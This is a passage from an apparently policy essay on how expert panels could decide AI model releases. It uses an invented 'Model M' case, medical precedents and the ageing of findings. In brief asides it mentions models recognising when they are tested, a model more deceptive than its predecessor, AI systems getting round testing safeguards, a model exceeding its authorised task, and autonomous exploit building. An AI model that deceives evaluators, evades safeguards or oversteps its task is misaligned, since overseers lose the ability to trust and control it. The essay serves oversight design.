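A minority statement records the dissenters' reasons, which might otherwise be lost in compromise wording. A vote of 10 to 3 doesn't show whether the three found a flaw in a test or simply wanted less risk. In the statement, the dissenters should name the question in dispute, cite the evidence and say what result would change their minds, so that others can test for it.

Any member who votes against the finding should be able to publish a dissenting statement on the same day as the main one. Requiring several signatures would silence a lone specialist who had noticed a mistake in her own field. If the last round of ratings still shows formal disagreement on a question, the main statement should explain both views, even if nobody votes against the finding.

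One objection to visible dissent is that it weakens the panel's influence. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones, so a panel without legal power may want to appear united. But the unanimous cases were probably easier, and whoever decides on a release should be more careful when experts are divided. A more practical worry is that members who know they can dissent will stop trying to persuade their colleagues. The panel can require dissenters to present their argument before the final vote, so that the majority has to answer it.

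### The vote on Model M

In the invented case, the panel finds that M has the capability described in question 1. The evidence meets the thresholds in questions 2, 3 and 4 but falls short on question 5, because fixes exist for only 140 of the 200 serious flaws. On question 6, two members want another test of whether M recognised that it was being tested. They can't point to a result or incident that suggests M recognised this, and no one else supports a delay.

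When the chair reads out the draft, the developer announces fixes for 12 more flaws. The panel keeps the figure of 140 because nobody has checked the new fixes. Even with them, the total would be 152, short of the 180 required.

The result on question 5 rules out public release, so the members vote on whether to allow limited access for the 150 vetted organisations. They press their buttons at the same moment, and the chair then reads out each name and vote. Ten members vote yes, and three vote no because they consider the risk too high. Limited access passes with one more vote than it needs.

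The dissenters are the hospital network defender, the patient representative and one of the members chosen by lot. In their minority statement, they argue that 60 serious flaws still have no confirmed fix, and that a criminal who stole a login from any of the 150 organisations could use M to find those flaws. They would change their votes if outside testers tried to steal logins at 20 of the organisations and failed at every one. The majority replies that software makers will repair the flaws sooner if defenders can use M, and that the developer can shut down a stolen account. None of the six questions covered how well the organisations protect their logins, so neither side has test results to support its view.

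## Publishing the statement and what such statements have achieved

Most people will learn of the panel's vote on Model M, the invented example, only from the consensus statement. A hospital manager who wants to know whether her staff may use M needs a short finding she can act on, while a specialist who doubts the finding needs enough detail to check it. The panel can serve both by putting the finding on the first page and the reasons after it.

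### What the statement contains

The panel has to name the exact configuration and users its finding covers. It then answers the locked questions in order, giving for each the threshold, the result, the documents it relied on, and how confident it is. NIH panels also answered set questions, but they left detailed treatment instructions to clinical guidelines. A release panel has to be more exact, because a developer will probably interpret a loosely worded condition in its own favor.

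Words such as "probably" are a poor way to express confidence in a formal finding because readers interpret them differently. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how authors at the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, instead use standard terms tied to numerical ranges ("very likely" means a probability of at least 90%). Where they can't agree, they may set out the competing interpretations.

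A release panel will rarely have enough data to estimate probabilities, but it can tie its confidence terms to the kind of evidence it had. High confidence could mean that two outside teams independently got the same result, moderate confidence that one did, and low confidence that the panel had only the developer's own result. On this scale, the panel would have moderate confidence in its answer to M's question 4, which depends on one evaluator's 1,000 tasks.

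The statement also needs the minority's reasons, the conditions, the name of whoever will check each condition, and an expiry date. The panel should also list what it did not examine, because readers may otherwise assume that it examined everything. For M, the list would include attackers who try repeatedly and the security of the 150 organisations' logins.

NIH posted the systematic review on the last day of each conference, when the panel released its statement. A release panel should likewise publish the open part of the evidence file with its statement. If it waits a week, journalists will have to rely on the developer's press release.

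The first page of the invented statement on M might read:

> The evidence supports limited access to Model M 1.0 for the 150 vetted organisations, but only through the hosted service with its filter and account monitoring switched on. The evidence does not support public release, because fixes exist for 140 of the 200 serious flaws that M found, and the threshold was 180. M met the limits on help to attackers, resistance to misuse and staying within its task, and the panel has moderate confidence in those results. The developer must report any stolen login to the panel's secretariat within 48 hours. Ten members voted for this finding. Three voted against it, and their dissent follows. The finding expires on 15 July 2027.

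The panel avoids the word "safe", which would cover far more than its six questions. The developer can see from the figures of 140 and 180 what it has to do before applying for public release. An outsider can also check the condition on stolen logins, because the organisation that lost one can report it too. But "met the limits" doesn't show how close the result on question 2 was, so the panel has to give the confidence interval and the limit in its full answer.

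### Reading the advice and acting on it

A panel's published statement may inform people and may change what they do. Whoever decides on the release may also use it to deflect criticism, and the public may find it more reassuring than the evidence justifies. The best evidence on whether such statements inform people and change their behavior comes from medicine, where researchers could compare the advice with hospital records.

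In the 1980s the research organisation RAND evaluated the NIH programme. *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) presents the main findings. For one part of the evaluation, researchers read the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state to check whether the patients' care followed 12 recommendations from four NIH panels. The panels covered breast cancer surgery, tests on breast tumours, caesareans and coronary bypass surgery. *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* (Sox) gives the share of cases that followed four of the recommendations.

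| Recommendation | Second year before the conference | Year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women with a previous caesarean try labour | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Take X-ray images of the heart's arteries on first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

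Doctors were already changing their practice before the conferences, so the differences between the first and last columns can't all be credited to the conferences. Of these four recommendations, only the receptor test was significantly more common after the conference than in the whole period before it, and 24 points of its 32-point rise came before the conference. The share of women trying labour rose from 11% to 29%, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this from the existing trend. Across all the recommendations, compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before them. For six of the criteria, fewer than half of the patients got the recommended care in the year after the conference.

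NIH had reached a fair share of the doctors it was aiming at, so doctors' not knowing about the statements explains only part of this. NIH also chose topics on which strong evidence already existed, and many doctors may have heard about that evidence before the panel met. Other kinds of publication don't clearly do better. Sox describes a review of 28 studies that tried to trace the influence of clinical trials on doctors. Ten were good enough to analyse, and only two of those had strong evidence that a published trial had changed practice.

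Researchers in Ontario surveyed hospitals and obstetricians before and after the release of a nationally endorsed consensus statement that recommended fewer caesareans, and compared what doctors knew, what they said they did and what they actually did. Between 87% and 94% of the obstetricians knew of the statement and more than 80% agreed with it, but they answered only 67% of the questions about its contents correctly. A third of the hospitals and obstetricians reported changing their practice. Obstetricians said that their rate of caesareans among women who had already had one had fallen from 72.2% to 61.1%.

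Hospital discharge records showed caesarean rates 15% to 49% higher than the obstetricians had reported, and the long upward trend had barely changed. The obstetricians may have been sincere, since people who agree with advice easily remember the times they followed it. *Retailing Research*, which discusses evidence in childbirth services, also distinguishes between informing practitioners and changing their behaviour. When a developer says it accepts a finding, a panel should ask for logs that show what the developer did.

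A randomised trial had more encouraging results. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended corticosteroids for women likely to give birth early, because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. In *Methods to encourage the use of antenatal corticosteroid therapy for fetal maturation* (1999), Laura Leviton of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and her colleagues tested two ways of spreading this advice among 27 hospitals. Doctors at 14 hospitals learned of it in the usual way, through publication and an endorsement by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Doctors at the other 13 got the same information, and for a year an influential doctor and a nurse at each hospital also organised lectures and case discussions, put reminders in patients' charts, and gave colleagues feedback on how often they used the drugs.

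The share of eligible women who received the drugs rose from 33.0% to 57.6% in the first group and from 32.9% to 68.3% in the second, so the extra effort added about 11 percentage points. AHCPR (1999), the federal agency that funded the trial, announced a "33 percent increase". It seems to have subtracted the first group's relative increase (75%) from the second's (108%), which gives a number that few readers could interpret. A release panel should publish the original percentages so that others can check any summary of them.

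The trial doesn't show how much the NIH statement achieved by itself, because all 27 hospitals received it and use of the drugs may already have been rising. Still, the increase of about 25 points with ordinary publicity was larger than any increase after a conference in the table above.

Much of the difference probably comes from the advice itself. Corticosteroids are cheap and easy to give, and by 1994 there were 17 randomised trials to support them. According to AHCPR, many obstetricians had underestimated the benefits, and a statement can correct a mistaken belief. The Ontario obstetricians already agreed with the advice on caesareans, but doctors can have reasons to operate that more information doesn't remove. A planned operation is easier to schedule than a long labour, and a doctor may fear a lawsuit if labour goes wrong.

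Even then, respected colleagues can make a difference. Sox lists a professional leader's support among the influences on doctors, along with how hard the new habit is to learn and whether payment favours the old one. In a later Ontario trial, respected local doctors taught their colleagues about labour after a caesarean. Vaginal births among women who had previously had a caesarean became 85% more common than in the comparison group. Auditing doctors' records and giving them feedback made no difference.

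An AI developer is more like the obstetricians in Ontario than those who had underestimated corticosteroids. It usually knows the main risks but has a strong commercial reason to launch anyway. The panel should therefore expect publication to achieve little unless a board, a large customer or a law requires the developer to respond. Leviton's methods would be more useful with the 150 organisations that may use M. Each could appoint someone to explain the conditions to colleagues, put a reminder on the login page and review the accounts every month.

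### When the decision-maker disagrees

The effect of advice is easier to see when one body makes the decision. The FDA usually follows its advisory committees, especially when they are unanimous, but it may be less likely to follow negative votes than positive ones. Harvard researchers studying committee votes from 2010 to 2021 found that the FDA approved 97% of new drugs after a positive vote and withheld approval from 67% after a negative one.

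This could mean that the FDA is more willing to overrule a committee that opposes a drug than one that supports it. But some of the companies may have returned with better evidence after a negative vote, in which case the committee's advice worked as intended. Yale researchers who studied committee meetings from 2008 to 2015, however, found that the FDA disagreed with about 22% of recommendations and was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases. The two teams counted different kinds of decision, so neither result shows whether the agency leans towards approval.

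A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees changed many decisions, because the FDA's own staff have usually analysed the same data and may have reached the same view independently. Disagreements are more informative, and the best known concerns aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

Biogen had stopped two large trials of its drug aducanumab early because they seemed likely to fail. Later analysis suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes.

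The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it has an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The effect here was removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason for approval. Three committee members resigned in protest.

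The FDA approved aducanumab for reasons its advisers had no chance to consider when they voted. The decision had some merit, since patients had few options and in 2023 a committee unanimously found that a trial of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had confirmed a benefit. But whoever receives a release panel's finding could also act on reasons the panel never considered, for instance by accepting that a model failed question 5 and releasing it because a rival had launched something similar. The duty to reply in writing should therefore require the developer to send any new argument back to the panel before acting on it.

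The drug was approved against the committee's advice, but the committee's doubts were on the public record for anyone deciding whether to use or pay for it. Some large hospitals declined to give it to patients. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted payment mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. The committee's vote made the weakness of the evidence hard to miss, though it wasn't the only reason for these outcomes, since the hospitals and Medicare could examine the trials themselves.

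An NIH panel met even stronger opposition in January 1997. It had to decide whether women in their forties should have regular mammograms, which are X-rays to detect breast cancer. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending them to every woman that age and that each woman should decide for herself. Richard Klausner, the director of the National Cancer Institute, said he was shocked. In February the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a non-binding resolution in favour of screening. In March the National Cancer Advisory Board recommended a mammogram every one or two years for women in their forties, and the institute adopted that advice.

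The senators had no special knowledge of the trials, and their unanimous vote within two weeks of the conference was not a scientific review. But the dispute was also about values. Screening a large number of healthy women prevents some deaths and causes many false alarms, and nobody can work out from statistics alone how many false alarms are worth accepting to save one life. Later experts have disagreed too. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine screening before 50, but in 2024 it recommended screening every two years from 40. If a public body had decided beforehand how much benefit would justify routine screening, the NIH panel could have judged only whether the trials showed that much. The thresholds for M separate the two decisions in this way.

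The advisory board's recommendation also helped Klausner justify setting aside another expert panel, since it gave the answer that he and the Senate preferred. An AI developer could do the same by consulting several panels and publicising the most favourable. To prevent this, a developer should name its panel when it applies and disclose every other review of the same model.

The cover a panel provides can also be useful. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had to defend the decision by a standard outsiders couldn't see. A panel's refusal would have given the company's leaders a clearer explanation for investors and customers, and might have made the decision easier. The same cover is dangerous if the chief executive ignores a warning from the company's own staff because the panel has approved the model. The written reply should therefore include the chief executive's own reasons for the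 release and anything the company has learned since the panel met.

### What came of the main AI statements

The main international statements on AI set out principles, research priorities or general evidence. They don't determine whether a specific model may be released, so they are only a rough guide to what a release panel's statement could achieve.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety came closest to proposing a release panel. They bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports the statement they agreed on in Venice in 2024. The scientists called for an international body to coordinate AI safety authorities and for independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. They also wanted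 developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without human help or enabling someone to build weapons of mass destruction.

The scientists suggested that, for the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before any further training or deployment. This would give a panel a veto and let it act earlier than a panel that reviews only public release. Neither the US nor the EU has adopted such a requirement.

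Part of the Venice statement resembles a later proposal from governments. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. The scientists may have influenced this proposal, but the governments cited a more immediate reason, which was that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

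The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is an agreement on research priorities that came out of a conference of about 100 participants from 11 countries, including university researchers from the US and China and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. Rival companies could support it fairly easily because better safety research helps them all and the agreement didn't require anyone to delay a product. For the same reason, it is hard to identify a project or release decision that would have been different without it.

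The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, surveys the evidence. Bengio led more than 100 experts, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts reported, as the UN's panel did a few months later, that models were getting better at recognising tests. They made no policy recommendations, so there is no promise to check. A release panel could use the report as background reading, much as NIH's panels used a systematic review, but it would need newer and more specific evidence on the model it was judging.

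The Paris call of 9 November 2026 contains more promises. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), from a Turkish broadcaster, also lists four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

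The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, and that developers will disclose their models' known risks. It also reports that governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

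The repository would be especially useful to a release panel, which could compare a new model with earlier ones without asking each developer for its results. But Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so two companies could publish the same bad result and make opposite decisions about release. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked a means of enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, supported its contents but said that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed them up.

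It is too early to judge the call by its results. OpenAI presented its programme of embedded assessors a week after signing, but Sam Altman had promised it in September, so the call can't have been the original reason for the programme. The list of signatories also caused some confusion, as Global News included Japan among the countries endorsing the call, while ABC Color reported only that Japan attended the meeting.

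The companies' promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had a clearer result. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve companies eventually had frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Some might have written one anyway, and the low scores show that a company could keep the promise without writing a good framework. But anyone could see which companies had kept it, because it called for a specific document by a set date. A release panel's conditions also need to specify what a company must do and by when.

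### Does AI policy have a way to reach consensus?

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, argued in October 2025 that AI policy had no genuine process for forming scientific consensus. He distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, summarising it, and getting experts to broadly agree on what it means. Universities, companies and journalists already produce evidence. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available, but he thinks it should keep to summarising, which had already taken more than 100 people many months. He thinks international summits are too political and don't go into enough scientific detail.

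He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, run trials of a consensus process modelled partly on the IPCC's. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so the process could include a much wider range of researchers than a small committee. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and look for reasoned agreement instead of taking votes. Where they still disagree, they describe the uncertainty and record dissent.

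One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that they don't need to agree on everything and that a good process would make their disagreements clearer. Another objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and company staff attend in large numbers and help lead it. He thinks the conference can manage this the way it manages paper reviewers' conflicts of interest. This reply is less convincing, because the conference can't replace its main source of money as easily as an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict.

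Bommasani argued that a panel needs both experts and a good method for reaching and reporting agreement. The UN later set up its scientific panel on AI, and critics said the panel's first report hid disagreement, which supports his argument.

A release panel would benefit from such a process. For example, if researchers agreed on how to score a model that cheats on a test, each drafting group wouldn't have to settle the matter again. But a panel can judge whether one model is ready for release without waiting for a consensus on AI risk in general.

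### False assurance

People may also rely on a statement for things the panel never considered. The NIH panel's 1994 endorsement of corticosteroids corrected the underuse of a good treatment, but it also helped encourage overuse. Many doctors gave their patients repeated courses, often with doses and schedules that no clinical trial had tested. At another NIH conference in 2000, a new panel again supported a single course but advised against routine repeat courses outside clinical trials.

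The same could happen with M. Suppose a software company builds M into a product for small businesses and advertises that "an independent panel has certified the AI inside". The panel approved M only for 150 organisations with trained security staff, and only with the filter on. A shop owner who sees the advertisement has no reason to suspect these limits, so she may connect M to her customer records and take fewer precautions than she would with an unreviewed model.

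The organisers can reduce this risk through the agreement that a developer signs when it applies. The agreement should require the developer to state the approved users, the configuration and the expiry date whenever it advertises the finding, and to require the same of companies that resell the model. It should also let the panel publish a correction if the developer or a reseller exaggerates the finding. A developer that breaks the agreement would lose its certification, and the panel would announce this.

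The organisers also need a public register, because copies of the first page will remain online long after the facts change. For each model, the register would list the current finding, the conditions and any failure to meet them. Advertisements and product pages would link to it. If the developer of M switched off the filter for some customers, the secretariat could note in the register that same day that the finding does not cover them, without waiting for the 13 members to meet again.

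## Keeping a decision valid while capabilities change

The finding on Model M, the invented example, expires on 15 July 2027, and the organisers need a reason for choosing that date. Medical researchers have measured how long findings in their field stay valid. The period they found is much too long for AI, and their methods help to explain why.

### How medical findings age

NIH did not review its consensus statements after releasing them. It called each one a "snapshot in time" and labelled it "historical" after five years because its contents were probably out of date by then. NIH rarely held a second conference on the same subject. It gave two recent examples, on hepatitis C in 2002 and vaginal birth after caesarean in 2010.

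The five-year rule of thumb was close to what researchers later measured. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines that a US health agency still had in circulation. They sent questionnaires to the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines go out of date within 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and a tenth within 3.6 years. They recommended checking each guideline every three years.

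The averages don't show the large differences between subjects. AHRQ (2002), the agency responsible for the guidelines, judged seven of them obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on unstable angina, heart failure and depression. The guidelines on pressure ulcers and cardiac rehabilitation were still sound, so even within heart medicine some advice lasted longer than other advice.

Kaveh Shojania and colleagues did a similar study of systematic reviews, *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007). They followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, and looked for the first sign that new evidence mattered, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance or changing in size by at least half. They found such a sign for 57 of the reviews, and the median time before one appeared was 5.5 years. But 23 reviews had a sign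 within two years of publication, and seven had one before they were published. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. No subject specialists helped judge the signs, so some may not have mattered much to doctors.

Part of the ageing happened before publication. Only 11 of the 100 reviews showed a sign of ageing within two years of the end of the search for studies, compared with 23 within two years of publication. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* covers 24 reviews, whose reports came out 3 to 17 months after the search ended. A panel should therefore measure the age of its finding from the last test, not from the day it publishes.

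### The pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has since led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures end in June 2026, but the pace has not obviously slowed since then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days that November.

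A short lead partly reflects the number of competitors, and a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a better guide to the speed of progress. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its older set of tasks had given 109 days, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by almost a fifth. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time, though slightly slower than these estimates.

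The NIH procedure took about 12 weeks from evidence file to final text. If horizons double every four months, they grow by more than 60% in that time.

### What can change after the vote

A successor model needs its own review, even if the version number has barely changed. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. Newman and colleagues quote Google's 2025 report on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed the company's early-warning mark for cyberattacks. Google warned that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level. The panel on M can reuse parts of its old file for version 1.1, such as the description of the account monitoring, but outside testers have to repeat the tests that depend on the weights.

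People may also get more out of the same model. M 1.0's weights are fixed, but customers can connect it to better tools, write better instructions, or run many copies that divide up the work. If the developer allows fine-tuning, customers can change the weights too. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.

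That is a large gain, but it comes from one benchmark and from models that are now old. A panel also can't apply the multiplier to M, because 34% of volunteers succeeded in M's trial, and 4.3 times 34% is 146%. A multiplier this large is possible only where a single agent usually fails, for instance where success rises from 5% to about 22%. Still, the study shows that testing one copy of a model can badly understate what several copies would do together. M's developer should therefore limit how many copies a customer can run together until someone has tested them together.

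Much smaller gains would matter for M. The upper ends of its confidence intervals on question 2 were 9.8 and 24.2 points, against limits of 10 and 25. If a new tool raised attackers' success with M from 34% to 35% and nothing else changed, M would exceed both limits.

Finally, the world around the model may change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Working on its own, it built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

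This result exposes a weakness in M's question 5, under which a flaw counts as repaired once a fix is available. If a cheap model can turn a fix into an attack before people install it, some of the 140 repaired flaws are still dangerous. In the next version of the question, a flaw should count as repaired only when most users have installed the fix.

But the same result lowers M's marginal risk, because attackers can now do some of this without M. Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how long a restricted model stays ahead of downloadable ones. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its release in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored 151.4 in April 2026. The margins of error overlap, and the scores measure general ability rather than hacking. Still, the comparison suggests that limited access may keep a capability out of general circulation for less than a year. Defenders have about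 that long to make their repairs. Once they have, public release may become acceptable even though M hasn't changed.

### How far the medical comparison goes

Tests of an AI model give only a hint of how its successor will behave, because the successor is a new system. Medical evidence, by contrast, lasts because the human body hardly changes. A trial of corticosteroids from the 1980s, for example, is still informative because babies' lungs mature as they did then.

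Medicine also has more trials to draw on. The reviews in Shojania's study included a median of 13 trials and 2,663 participants. M's file contains one randomised trial, with 1,500 volunteers, which nobody has repeated. One more trial usually makes little difference to a review of 13, but a second trial of M could reverse the answer to question 2.

Another difference from medicine is that AI systems have adversaries. The nearest medical parallel is bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, but people who want to misuse M can also learn from the panel's statement which safeguards the testers attacked, and share any method that works. A finding about safeguards can therefore become invalid suddenly, without the gradual trend that a doubling time describes.

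Victims of AI misuse also differ from patients harmed by drugs. A patient usually accepts a drug's risks in return for its benefits, and if she falls ill, her doctor knows what she took. A hospital hit by a cyberattack never accepted the risk and probably can't tell which AI model the attacker used, if any. Regulators learn of drugs' side effects through reports of adverse events, but these differences make that system hard to copy for AI. Most such reports would have to come from the developer's logs.

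Despite these differences, such reports are needed for the same reason. Trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every danger. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a longer trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A release panel should likewise assume that its file is incomplete and arrange for someone to keep looking for dangers.

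Recalls work better for hosted AI models than for drugs, because a developer can switch off a model for everyone within hours, while recalled pills stay in people's cupboards. But as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, a sudden shutdown hurts customers who depend on the model, so the panel should decide in advance how much notice they get.

Since nobody can recall published weights, an expiry date on a finding about them shows readers that the evidence is old but doesn't make anyone safer. People can also attach better tools to their copies every year, so before approving publication, the panel has to consider what the model might do with tools that don't exist yet.

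### Setting the expiry date

A fixed review date can waste effort in a slow field and come too late in a fast one, as Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* Shekelle's three-year rule for reviewing guidelines was based on data about how quickly they had gone out of date. Nobody has comparable data for findings on AI models, so a panel has to estimate the interval from the pace of the field.

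Let *d* be the time in which some measure of capability doubles, and let *g* be the growth that the panel will tolerate before it looks again. After a time *T*, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). Setting this equal to *g* and solving for *T* gives:

*T* = *d* × log₂(*g*)

If the doubling time is four months and the panel tolerates growth by a factor of 1.5, the interval is 4 × 0.585, or about 2.3 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it is about 4.1 months.

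| Doubling time | Interval if the panel tolerates 1.5 times | Interval if the panel tolerates 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 months | 2 months |
| 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 months | 2.3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 4.1 months | 7 months |

The formula measures change around a released model, such as better rivals and attack tools, while the model's own weights stay the same. When the interval on M runs out, the panel has less reason to trust comparisons it made under different conditions. The expiry doesn't mean that M has become 1.5 or 2 times as dangerous.

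A time horizon also does not measure risk. Models that can handle tasks 50% longer might cause no additional attacks, or they might cause many if an important kind of attack had been just beyond the abilities of earlier models. Choosing *g* therefore requires judgement, and the drafting group should choose it when it locks the questions.

The doubling time may itself change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If time horizons accelerated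 by the same amount, a doubling time of four months would fall to two, and every interval would be half as long.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts exaggerate progress because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Faisal also reports that models remain weaker than people on work that needs judgement.

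Naam's objection is a good reason to use a longer interval for a model that gives legal or business advice. It is weaker for M, because breaking into a network is much like a benchmark task, where the result is known at once. A panel on cyber skills should therefore use the faster estimates.

The NIH timetable takes about 2.8 months from evidence file to final text, so if the panel counts from the end of testing, a finding valid for 2.3 months would expire before the final text appeared. To avoid this, the panel can work faster or tolerate more change. M's organisers, who used the NIH timetable for this first review, tolerate growth by a factor of two, which gives M four months. In the invented case, the file closed on 15 March 2027, the panel announced its finding on 28 April, and the final text came out on 9 June. That leaves five weeks before the finding expires on 15 July.

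### Reacting before the date

Something can still go badly wrong within four months. A re-review trigger is an event that reopens the finding early, and it deals with changes that somebody notices. Each trigger needs a clear test and a stated consequence, or the developer and the panel will argue over whether it has occurred. M's statement could include the following triggers.

| Event | Who reports it | Consequence |
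|---|---|---|
| The developer changes M's weights | Developer | The finding does not cover the new version |
| M gets a new tool or can work unattended for more than eight hours | Developer | Outside testers repeat the affected tests before customers get the change |
| A new method gets usable help with more than 5 of 100 prohibited tasks | Anyone | The developer blocks the method within 72 hours or suspends access |
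| M goes beyond its authorised task while working for a customer | Developer or customer | The chair decides within five days whether to recall the panel |
| A downloadable model matches M on the 20 test networks | Outside testers | The panel reconsiders its refusal of public release |

The last trigger could lead the panel to loosen its finding. Without a trigger like it, the panel would respond only to bad news, and M might stay restricted long after the restriction had stopped protecting anyone.

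The main weakness of triggers is that the developer has to report most of them and may prefer not to look hard for them. An outside investigator can reduce this problem by reading a random sample of M's logs each month. The expiry date covers changes that everyone misses.

Some changes are so routine that reopening the finding each time would be wasteful. For example, M's developer might update its filter every week to block new attacks. For AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA handles such changes through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress explicitly authorised in December 2022. In its application, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what harm each might do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

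A plan for M could allow any filter update as long as the filter still blocks a fixed set of 2,000 harmful requests. Outside testers would choose the requests and keep them hidden from the developer. The developer would publish each test result in the panel's register. The plan would not cover new weights, new tools or new kinds of customer.

The method works less well for M than for a medical device. A device that reads chest X-rays has one job, so its maker can check whether it still does that job after an update. M has thousands of uses, and a filter update that passes the fixed test may let through something nobody thought to test for. The plan also covers only the developer's own changes, so it can't replace the triggers for outside events.

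Medical researchers have tried to shorten the delay between new evidence and new advice by updating reviews continuously. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* explains why ordinary updates fall behind. Three years after reviewing animal studies of nerve pain, one team searched again and found 11,000 new publications to screen. An update can also take as much work as the original review.

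AI tests are easier to repeat than clinical trials because many run automatically. The panel's secretariat could have M attempt the 20 test networks every week with the best tools then available to the public. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. An alarm should therefore lead to a second, more careful test, not an immediate suspension.

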